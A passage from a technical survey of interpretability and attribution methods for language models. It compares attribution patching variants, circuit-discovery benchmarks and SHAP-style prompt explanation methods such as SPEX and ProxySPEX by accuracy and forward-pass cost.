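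Integrated gradients give better estimates when the function is curved. In the softmax example, averaging the gradient at four evenly spaced points between the two activations gives an estimate of −3.56. The edge version, EAP-IG, moves the whole model from one prompt to the other in a few steps, typically five, so it can score all edges together with a few forward and backward passes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that these scores mix each edge's own effect with interactions, because everything moves at once.

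AtP*, a method from Kramár and colleagues, instead repairs the two failures directly. For saturation, it recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched scores and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This gives exactly −3.51 in the example, where the metric depends linearly on the attention weight. This recomputation for all heads takes less computation than two forward passes.

To reduce cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. In the example above, blocking the later layer leaves the direct effect of 1.0. If the model has 24 layers, the average is about 0.05 instead of 0.01. That is half of the true effect, but it makes the component much harder to overlook. This fix takes more compute than the other one because of the extra backward passes, although reusing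 intermediate results roughly halves their number.

They tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, scoring neurons and the parts of attention heads separately at each token position. The prompts included a sentence about Mary and John, a pair asking which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, and two unrelated pieces of web text. Every method they compared used its estimates only to decide the order in which to patch components exactly. They compared the methods by the total number of forward passes needed to find and check the components with the largest true effects.

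Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than patching in random order, and it also beat methods that patch components in groups. AtP* was even better at finding the last few important components. The fix for cancellation helped less when the effects were averaged over many prompts, because different components cancel on different prompts.

Exact patching of the top-ranked components removes false positives, but it does not find important components that the estimate ranked low. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that don't, and use a statistical test to put an upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed. The comparison is unbiased only if the components' effects are additive. Backup heads violate this assumption, though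 exact patching of single components can also miss them.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang keep the next term of the Taylor expansion:

corrected effect = ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. H is far too large to compute in full, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly. For large changes, the method splits the patch into several steps and recomputes both terms at each one.

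They argue that most of the error comes from the network after the component, not from the component itself. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). A correction based on the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

The table shows the average error on the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

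| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

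On indirect objects, the five-step correction removes most of the error in two of the three models. In Pythia-410M, the activations change so much that a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. In the softmax example, a single step undershoots, giving −0.39 instead of −3.51, because the slope and second derivative are both small at the starting point. Five steps give −3.68.

The remaining errors on factual recall are puzzling. Adding up the slope along a path gives the total change, so integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. Yet they leave an error of 40.6% on Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as the error left by the five-step correction. On Pythia-410M's indirect objects, the error rose from 17.3% with 10 points to 18.5% with 35. Either the metric changes abruptly between the points, or the gradient calculation and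 the patching runs measure slightly different changes, in which case adding points would not help.

### When the correction takes longer than the exact test

Integrated gradients with 10 points take 10 forward and 10 backward passes per prompt for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for their one-step correction on models with at least 8 billion parameters. Exact patching takes one forward pass per head, about a thirtieth of the computation. At the same speed, it would take about 20 GPU-hours and have no approximation error.

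They also describe a faster version of the correction that handles all components in the same two backward passes. For component i, this joint calculation gives

δᵢ(Hδ)ᵢ = δᵢHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ

where the sum runs over all other components j. Only the first term belongs to component i alone, and the others are interactions. These can be large. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared the combined size of a head's interaction terms with its own term in Qwen3-8B. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152.

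Zhang and Wang also propose flagging unreliable estimates and correcting only those. They flag an estimate when its reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, is above 0.3. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 has an exact effect of 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching gives an estimate of 0.174, which ranks 27th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, and the correction raises its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th.

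The score identifies this head correctly, but computing the score already requires the second-order term. Once the experimenter has that term for every component, adding it everywhere takes no further passes. The reported saving, 97% of the benefit for 28% of the computation, therefore cannot include the computation needed for the scores. Flagging heads could still save computation by limiting the five-step correction to those that need it.

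### Learning the error from a few exact patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang's method, Guided-AP, appeared in October 2026 and uses exact patches in two ways. An exact patch replaces one estimate with the true effect, and it also shows by how much attribution patching was wrong. If many components share a similar error, a few exact patches can help correct the rest. For one prompt and one layer of MLP neurons, the procedure is:

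1. Run attribution patching on all neurons.
2. Patch 64 neurons exactly, drawn evenly from those with small and large estimates, and take the median of the errors.
3. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates exactly.
4. Add the median error to every remaining estimate.

The table compares methods on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 MLP neurons per layer. The reported error is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute exact effects. Times are in seconds per layer on one Nvidia L40S GPU. The second-order corrections cover only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

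| Method | Indirect objects | Factual recall | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47%, 0.3 s | 1.83%, 0.3 s | 1.40%, 0.3 s |
| Exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.29%, 2.6 s | 1.73%, 1.3 s | 0.91%, 1.7 s |
| Second-order, one step | 1.32%, 18.7 s | 1.76%, 18.7 s | 1.03%, 18.8 s |
| Second-order, five steps | 1.31%, 169 s | 1.76%, 169 s | 0.93%, 170 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.95%, 2.7 s | 1.23%, 1.3 s | 0.72%, 1.6 s |
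| Exact patches of all neurons | 0%, 125 s | 0%, 53 s | 0%, 69 s |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. In a separate measurement on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. Exact patches also run efficiently in batches, so for single components the second-order correction has little advantage over measuring the effect directly.

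The sample in step 2 must be random because neurons with large estimates have different errors from the typical neuron. When Zhang and colleagues instead computed the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the error on Gemma-2-9B's indirect objects.

On Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, Guided-AP patched 1% of the 25,600 neurons in each layer. Its error was 1.09% on indirect objects (10 prompts), 1.09% on factual recall (31 prompts) and 0.66% on subject-verb agreement (40 prompts), and it took 3.5 to 6.5 seconds per layer on four GPUs. Patching only the neurons with the largest estimates took 91, 52 and 21 seconds respectively to reach the same errors. These results come from three layers.

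Guided-AP's advantage depends on the accuracy required. For a target error of at most 1% on Gemma-2-9B, it was 7.9 times faster on indirect objects than exactly patching the components with the largest estimates. On subject-verb agreement, 32 exact patches were enough and took a third as long as Guided-AP. On factual recall, Guided-AP did not reach the 1% target.

Part of the gain may come from rounding. Every exact effect is measured against the same clean value of the metric, so an error in that value shifts all the effects equally, and a shared correction would remove the shift. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final readout at higher precision, the gain over exactly patching the largest estimates fell from 17% to about 10% for Gemma-2-9B on indirect objects, and from 11% to 4% for Qwen3-14B on subject-verb agreement.

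The correction also matters little for finding only the most important neurons. Guided-AP and exact patching of the neurons with the largest estimated effects both found almost all of the top ten. The correction helps with the many small effects, which matter for totals over thousands of neurons.

### Reusing errors across prompts

The error in a component's gradient estimate often recurs on other prompts of the same task. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches of attention heads on 50 calibration prompts, then used each measured head's average error to correct its average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this lowered the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without any exact patches on the new prompts. Using the 1,600 measurements directly as average effects gave results 6 to 15 times worse.

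The same correction raised the error for Qwen2.5-7B on indirect objects by 52%. The calibration favoured prompts on which a head's estimate was large, and the head's error on those prompts may differ from its error on others. The correction produced no clear gain on subject-verb agreement.

Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would make up for its calibration time after 500 to 2,700 prompts. In an analysis of 100 prompts, using the same time to run additional exact patches was better in every setting. Most of the patching experiments described so far used at most a few hundred prompts, so the correction would have made up for its calibration time in few of them.

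### What the MIB benchmark measures

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

Each method scores the model's edges or components. The benchmark then builds circuits from the highest-scoring ones at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of all edges, and gives everything outside the circuit its activations from a different prompt. It measures the share of the logit difference that each circuit recovers:

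f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

Two scores summarise f over all circuit sizes. CPR is the area under the curve of f, where higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, where lower is better. A method whose circuits behaved exactly like the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out components that reduce the logit difference has a larger logit difference than the full model. A CPR of 2 shows that a method separates helpful components from harmful ones, but the circuit no longer closely matches the model's behavior.

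In the 2025 comparison, EAP-IG had the best average on both scores. Exact edge patching, which Mueller and colleagues had enough compute to run only on the smaller models, did well on GPT-2 small but poorly elsewhere. On the indirect-object task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. On a network with a known circuit, exact patching ranked a true edge above a false one 28% of the time, which is worse than chance.

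Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they used fewer examples for exact patching because it was slow, and patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the result on the known circuit, since random noise would move the score towards 50%, not far below it.

Other methods learn the circuit by gradient descent. They give each edge an adjustable mask and search for the fewest edges that preserve the model's behaviour. One such method, UGS, closely matched EAP-IG on indirect objects, but on multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B it had a CMD of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for EAP-IG. It also needed too much memory for the larger models.

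### GIM and RelP

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) deliberately estimate something other than the effect of a single patch. They start from a kind of self-repair within an attention head. Suppose the head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens that carry the same information. Suppressing either token's attention score moves all the weight to the other token, so the output stays the same. Suppressing both scores changes the output, but the gradient for each score alone is zero.

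Their method, GIM, makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes each softmax as if the scores were closer together, so that redundant tokens no longer cancel each other's gradients.
- It treats the scale factor in each normalisation layer as fixed. Otherwise the layer amplifies the remaining components when one is removed, which hides part of the loss.
- It halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input multiply each other. If an input of 3 becomes 12 on one side and 15 on the other, their product is 180. Removing the input changes the product by 180, but the ordinary gradient estimate counts both sides in full and gives 360.

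The table shows CPR for the six settings tested in both papers, with second-order scores from Zhang and Wang and the rest from Edin and colleagues. The two papers' values for EAP and EAP-IG agree closely, except for EAP on science questions, where Zhang and Wang found 1.43.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Second-order, five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
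| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect objects | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect objects | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

Across the 11 settings Edin and colleagues tested, GIM's average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. GIM and EAP-IG had about the same CMD, so GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, but its circuits do not reproduce the full model more closely than EAP-IG's.

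Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that RelP, another modified backward pass, is the best attribution method on MIB. Edin and colleagues did not include RelP in their comparison, so their results do not show which of the two is better.

RelP keeps the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each activation function fixed at their values on the prompt. This makes the model close to linear, and one backward pass gives the scores. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make verbs agree with their subjects. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly on held-out sentences. In almost all settings, RelP did better than integrated gradients with ten backward passes.

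On tasks like the Mary-and-John sentence, the main function of four heads in GPT-2 small is to influence where the name movers attend. A method that holds attention weights fixed leaves out this effect. Subject-verb agreement may depend less on such effects, so the method's success there may not carry over to the Mary-and-John sentence.

### Good circuits from poor estimates

GIM does much worse when tested on the effects of single heads. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, it had a higher error than plain attribution patching on the five most important heads in 12 of 13 settings. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 46% of the top five heads and GIM found 24%.

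MIB and these experiments measure different things. MIB's circuit test removes thousands of edges together, so a method scores better if it credits each of two redundant components, even though the correct score for patching either one alone is close to zero. MIB also uses only the order of the edges, so a method can misjudge every effect by the same factor of two without lowering its score.

On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found an average error over all heads of 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for their own correction. By this measure, GIM improves on attribution patching, even though it is worse on the heads that matter most. Edin and colleagues say that whether to measure single or joint effects depends on the causal question. They add that GIM assumes that all interacting attention scores change together, which will not hold for every input.

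### Variation with data and settings

The circuit found also depends on the prompts and the method's settings. Zhang and Wang cite Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2026), who treat circuit discovery as a statistical estimate and document how unstable it is when these vary.

The choice of replacement activations is one such setting. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Mueller and colleagues measured a CMD of 0.03 when EAP used activations from a matched prompt and 0.29 when it used average activations. The test also used matched prompts, which favours circuits found in the same way. Even so, the difference shows that the same method, applied to the same model and task, can yield circuits of very different quality depending on the replacement activations.

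The accuracy of the gradient estimate also depends on the replacement values. In Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching had a median error of 7.4% when they replaced one token of the prompt at random, 16.1% when they replaced activations with those from unrelated prompts, and 18.3% when they replaced them with zeros. Accuracy under one kind of replacement is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under another, and it is better to check against a few exact patches on the prompts under study.

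## Experiments that explain long prompts with fewer model calls

Every method that explains a long prompt with fewer forward passes relies on an assumption about the prompt or the model, and the saving is only worthwhile where that assumption holds. For example, people who score whole sentences assume that most of them aren't worth splitting into words, and people who explain a large model through a small one assume that both react to the prompt in the same way.

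### Large passages first, words later

MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores the sentences of a prompt, splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and then scores the resulting mix of parts. Suppose a prompt has 50 sentences of 20 words each, and the user runs ten masks per part. Scoring all 1,000 words at once takes 10,000 forward passes, while scoring the sentences takes 500. If the user then splits the top three sentences into words, the second round has 60 words and 47 whole sentences, which takes 1,070 passes. The two rounds take 1,570 passes in total, less than a sixth as many as scoring every word at once.

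MExGen can use several scoring methods, all of which need passes in proportion to the number of parts. One, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that uses five or ten masks per part instead of a fixed number in the thousands. Each mask removes only a few parts, so the altered prompts stay close to the original. Another, L-SHAP, removes only combinations of neighbouring parts. It takes about four masks per part if each part is combined only with its immediate neighbours.

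Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts of each text, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how much the output changed. The table gives the area under the resulting curve (higher is better). PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default for text, automatically groups tokens into spans. It ran with at least as many model calls as C-LIME and L-SHAP.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
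|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| One-sentence news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP in every row of the table, but only slightly on Flan-UL2, which is the largest model, with 20 billion parameters. PartitionSHAP also chose its own spans, so its lower scores may come partly from worse spans rather than from how it assigns credit. Leave-one-out scores beat PartitionSHAP in three of the five rows and need only one pass per part. On DistilBart, C-LIME's extra passes improved the results by less than 5%. In the survey of 88 practitioners, significantly more people judged C-LIME faithful than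 L-SHAP, although the two are close in the table.

Asking the model which parts of the text it relied on takes only one call. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report in the published version of their paper that MExGen's explanations were more faithful than such self-explanations, including DeepSeek-V3's.

The main risk of working from coarse to fine is that the first round discards something important. If two sentences state the same fact, both get a leave-one-out score near zero and neither is split further. C-LIME and L-SHAP can detect the redundancy if a mask removes both sentences together, which for L-SHAP requires the sentences to be close to each other. The risk is greatest when the user splits only a few units. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which applied MExGen with L-SHAP to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, split only the top-ranked sentence of each paragraph.

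### Parts that a programmer would recognise

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduced FeatureSHAP, which divides a programming prompt into units such as the task description or a constraint on upper and lower case, since sentences are not always the natural parts. For source code, the units can be method signatures, blocks or pieces of documentation. FeatureSHAP removes different combinations of these units, measures how similar each new output is to the original, and computes Shapley values from the similarities. It works with models that return only text.

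Most of the reduction in model calls comes from the small number of units. A prompt with five units has only 32 masks, so even exact Shapley values are practical to compute. The same prompt might have 60 tokens, which would give about 10¹⁸ masks. Vitale and colleagues report that an explanation takes a few seconds and needs much less computation than a token-level one.

FeatureSHAP's scores were tested by adding irrelevant material to prompts and keeping only the additions that left the model's output unchanged. FeatureSHAP gave these additions negligible scores, lower than those from random scoring, a language model asked to judge the parts of the prompt, or token-level methods. This is a reasonable check, but keeping only those additions makes it easier to pass. Removing one of them from the full prompt doesn't change the output, so it can get a nonzero score only from masks that also remove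 other parts.

They also surveyed 37 professionals who regularly program with language models. The participants said the explanations were meaningful and helped them decide whether to trust the generated code. The survey collected only opinions, so it doesn't show whether participants accepted more correct code or rejected more faulty code. FeatureSHAP's scores also run from 0 to 1, so they can't show that a unit worked against the output.

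### When only a few parts matter

A long prompt often contains a few passages that determine the answer and many that have no effect. ContextCite, a method from 2024, exploits this by fitting a linear surrogate with lasso, as Kang and colleagues describe. Its value function measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer when parts of the context are missing. Lasso chooses the coefficients w that minimise

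(sum of squared errors on the masks) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of w)

The second term penalises every nonzero coefficient, so parts with little effect get a score of exactly zero. The user usually chooses the λ that gives the best predictions on held-out masks.

An ordinary regression with 1,000 parts needs at least 1,000 masks, because it has 1,000 unknown coefficients. If only ten parts matter, the masks only have to show which ten they are and how large their effects are. Results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, suggest that the number of masks needed grows with the number of parts that matter times the logarithm of the total number of parts. For ten parts out of 1,000, that product is about 100, and the number of masks needed is the product times a constant that depends on the noise.

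Lasso reduces the number of masks needed, but its surrogate is still linear and has the same limits. For "never fails to impress", the best linear fit has an R² of 0.39 however many masks the user runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports the same limit in experiments on long texts, where adding masks stopped improving lasso's fit.

### When only a few interactions matter

A surrogate can include a term for every group of parts, but the number of groups grows as nᵈ for groups of up to d parts. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, assumes that only a few of these terms are large and searches for them without listing the rest. It writes the value function as a Fourier transform, a sum of terms that each depend on whether a mask keeps an even or an odd number of the parts in one group:

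v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(number of parts of T that the mask S keeps)

In "never fails to impress", the pair "never" and "fails" has the largest coefficient, F = 1. This term raises the rating by 1 when both words are present or both are absent, and lowers it by 1 when only one is present. Adding this term to the best linear fit raises R² from 0.39 to 0.96.

SPEX finds such groups in a way that resembles a game of twenty questions. For a prompt of 93 to 215 parts with the standard settings, it works as follows:

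1. Run 256 masks with a structure that sorts all possible groups into 256 bins. Each bin reveals only the sum of the coefficients in it.
2. Run the 256 masks again 40 times, each time flipping a different fixed set of parts from kept to removed or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped parts.
3. Where one coefficient dominates a bin, read its group from the 40 signs. The flips follow an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communication, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
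4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from all the bins and look for new ones that now dominate.

SPEX does this with three different ways of sorting the groups, so the number of forward passes is

3 × 256 × (1 + 40) = 31,488

Butler and colleagues, who include most of the SPEX team, give a lower figure of about 20,000 model calls for 100 parts. Either way, the number of calls increases little with the length of the prompt. It is 43,008 for 974 to 1,992 parts, only 37% more than for 93 to 215 parts.

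Kang and colleagues tested the surrogates on 10,000 new random masks per text. They ran the film reviews through DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, and the question-answering tasks through Llama 3.2 3B. All methods in the table used the same number of masks.

| Text | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf values | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
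| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| The same, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX fits better than the linear methods throughout, though its advantage is small in some cases. On short texts, a method that lists every interaction can fit as well or better. For texts of 16 to 31 sentences, a surrogate that included all groups of up to three sentences reached an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX.

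The interactions themselves can also be informative. In one example with 128 sentences from several articles, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In another, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was moving away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini got the question wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". That combination is typical of the original problem, which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version.

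### Why SHAP does so badly at predicting outputs

Even exact Shapley values can predict masked outputs worse than a constant would, so the negative figures in the table don't necessarily mean the estimates are poor. For "never fails to impress", the exact values are 2/3, 2/3 and 5/3, and their R² over all eight masks is −0.19.

The cause is efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full and the empty prompt. This requirement forces the surrogate's average prediction over all masks to lie halfway between those two outputs. In the example, that is 1.5, but the model's average output is 0.5. Lowering every prediction by 1 would raise R² to 0.38, almost the best possible for a linear surrogate.

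Long prompts can make the mismatch much worse. A random mask removes about half of the words, and the resulting outputs may differ little from one another. Suppose the full prompt has a value of 10 and the empty one a value of 0, while half-masked prompts average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. Linear scores that satisfy efficiency predict an average of 5 for the half-masked prompts, which is 3 too high, so R² can be at most −8. Kang and colleagues likewise consider SHAP's result unsurprising, because Shapley values are designed to add up and not to predict masked outputs. Estimation errors may also contribute, since SHAP's R² changes erratically with length. On questions that need counting or arithmetic, it goes from 0.14 to −5.29 and then to −0.23 as the texts get longer.

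Predicting the outputs of random masks is therefore an unfair test of whether SHAP divides credit correctly. The test also favours Banzhaf values, which are by definition the best linear fit when all masks count equally. It is fair for the few people who want to use the scores to predict what the model will do when half the prompt is missing.

SHAP does much better on a different test, which removes the highest-scoring parts. In the MExGen comparison, PartitionSHAP's result was within 4% of C-LIME's in two of the five rows. This test depends only on the order of the scores, not on their sum. The two sets of experiments used different versions of SHAP and different models, but their results conflict less than they seem to, because a set of scores can rank the parts well and still predict the outputs badly.

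### Masks in complementary pairs

The Fourier form also shows which interactions affect a Shapley value. Kang and colleagues derive the formula

φᵢ = −2 × Σ F(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over all groups T that contain part i and have an odd number of members. Groups of two, four or six parts drop out completely. The interaction between "never" and "fails" is the largest in the example, yet it has no influence on the Shapley values of the three words. "Never" gets −2 × (−0.25 − 0.25/3) = 2/3, from its own coefficient and that of the group of three.

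One option is to run masks in complementary pairs, where the second mask keeps exactly the parts of the prompt that the first removes. Interactions among an even number of parts contribute equally to both outputs, so subtracting one output from the other cancels them. Half the difference is the odd part of the value function, which determines the Shapley values.

| First mask keeps | Second mask keeps | Half the difference | Shapley prediction |
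|---|---|---|---|
| all three words | nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| never, fails | impress | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| never, impress | fails | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| fails, impress | never | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The exact Shapley values have an R² of 0.89 on these differences, compared with −0.19 on the outputs themselves. A test on complementary pairs would therefore judge SHAP scores more fairly, because it does not penalise them for interactions that they leave out by definition.

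Pairs can also make estimates more precise, but each pair takes two forward passes. For the same number of passes, pairs reduce the noise in an equal-weight linear fit only if even-sized interactions account for more of the unexplained variance than odd-sized ones. In the example, the two-word interaction contributes 1.0 to that variance and the three-word interaction contributes 0.06, so the gain is large. The gain will also be large for most prompts if interactions between two parts are generally the strongest.

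### Fitting trees to the masked outputs

SPEX needs so many masks because it assumes that few groups interact but nothing about which ones. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a group interacts, smaller groups within it tend to interact too. If three words interact, for instance, pairs of those words usually do as well. They took 20 inputs from two tasks, ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9, and looked at the strongest interactions. When they removed one member from these groups, more than 80% of the resulting groups were also among the strongest. However, neither task used a generative language model. One used DistilBERT and the other used CLIP, which matches images with captions.

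ProxySPEX uses this structure in three steps:

1. Run the model on random masks, each of which keeps every part with a probability of one half.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree that splits on "never" and then on "fails" represents their interaction, and it tends to find the second split only after the first has proved useful, so trees suit nested interactions.
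3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients, which needs no further runs of the model, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the fit.

Butler and colleagues set the number of masks to α × n × log₂(n), with α between 2 and 8. For 256 parts and α = 8, this gives

8 × 256 × 8 = 16,384 forward passes

The table compares this with other methods, for a prompt of 1,000 tokens divided into 256 parts. GPU times are based on the earlier estimate of two seconds per pass for Llama 3.1 405B. For methods that delete text, these times are upper limits.

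| Method | Forward passes | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores | 257 | 9 minutes |
| L-SHAP with immediate neighbours | about 1,000 | 35 minutes |
| C-LIME, ten masks per part | 2,560 | 1.4 hours |
| ProxySPEX, α = 2 | 4,096 | 2.3 hours |
| LIME, default | 5,000 | 2.8 hours |
| ProxySPEX, α = 8 | 16,384 | 9 hours |
| SPEX, standard settings | 35,328 | 20 hours |

The often-quoted tenfold reduction is in the number of masks ProxySPEX needs to match SPEX's fit on the film reviews and the image captions, and it does not follow from the formula. With α = 8, the formula gives ProxySPEX nearly half of SPEX's standard number of masks for a prompt of 256 parts. Above roughly 540 parts, ProxySPEX uses more masks than SPEX, because its number grows faster with the length of the prompt.

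On four datasets whose inputs had up to 512 parts, ProxySPEX's fit was about 15% to 25% better than lasso's on average, and its advantage grew with the number of masks. Running time fell by less than the number of masks did, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. For a very large model, forward passes would take nearly all of the time, so the speedup should be closer to the tenfold reduction in masks.

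The two papers disagree about how well SPEX works with few masks. Kang and colleagues report that it often beat linear surrogates even with about 2,000 masks. Butler and colleagues found that it could compete with lasso only at the larger numbers of masks they tested. When they used the scores to choose which parts to remove, SPEX with the most masks beat lasso on only one of the four datasets, the film reviews. Someone who can run a few thousand forward passes therefore has little reason to choose SPEX over lasso, and ProxySPEX looks like the better choice if interactions matter.

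ProxySPEX does poorly when interactions are not nested. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten interactions of exactly five parts each, with no effects from smaller groups, and the trees represented it poorly. A prompt could behave this way if, for example, the answer changed only when five separate conditions were all met. Measuring R² on masks not used to fit the trees reveals this failure, but requires some extra forward passes.

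### The same method applied to attention heads

ProxySPEX needs only a list of parts that can be present or absent and a number for each combination, so it also works for model components. Butler and colleagues applied it to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, three layers (96 heads) at a time. Each mask sets the outputs of the removed heads to zero and scales up the outputs of the remaining heads to compensate. The value of a mask is the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice history questions.

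The experiment used 5,000 random masks for each group of layers. Each mask was tested on all 120 questions, so each group required 600,000 forward passes. At about 1.7 seconds per mask on one H100 GPU, a group took about two and a half hours. Removing every pair of heads separately would take almost as many masks, 4,657, and would measure the interactions in a nearly intact model. The random masks remove half of the heads at once, so they also give evidence about groups of more than two heads, but they describe a heavily altered model.

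The researchers then used the surrogate to decide which heads to remove permanently, and tested the smaller models on the other 111 questions. Models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with lasso or the best of 5,000 random choices. With 111 questions, the standard error of each accuracy is four to five percentage points, so small differences between the methods mean little. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for much more of the variation in the last three layers than in the first three.

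These results do not replace activation patching, because accuracy over many questions does not show how the model handles a particular prompt, and zeros are a crude replacement for a head's output. However, the procedure does not require zeros. An experimenter could instead insert activations from a corrupted prompt and use the logit difference as the metric, so that each random mask would patch many heads at once.

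### Getting more from each output

A good surrogate also lets an experimenter reuse model outputs. Formulas convert its Fourier coefficients into Shapley values, Banzhaf values and several kinds of interaction score without another forward pass, so kernel weights or scoring rules that normally need separate samples can share one set of masks. The converted scores are only as accurate as the surrogate, and a surrogate fitted to prompts with about half their content masked may be less accurate for the nearly complete prompts that count heavily in Shapley values.

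When a method has the model write a new answer to each masked prompt, generating text may take most of the time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues mention TextGenSHAP, which uses speculative decoding to compute Shapley values for generated text faster. In speculative decoding, the large model checks several drafted tokens in one forward pass instead of producing them one by one. The technique needs the model's output probabilities, so it does not help with a model that returns only text.

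### A small model in place of a large one

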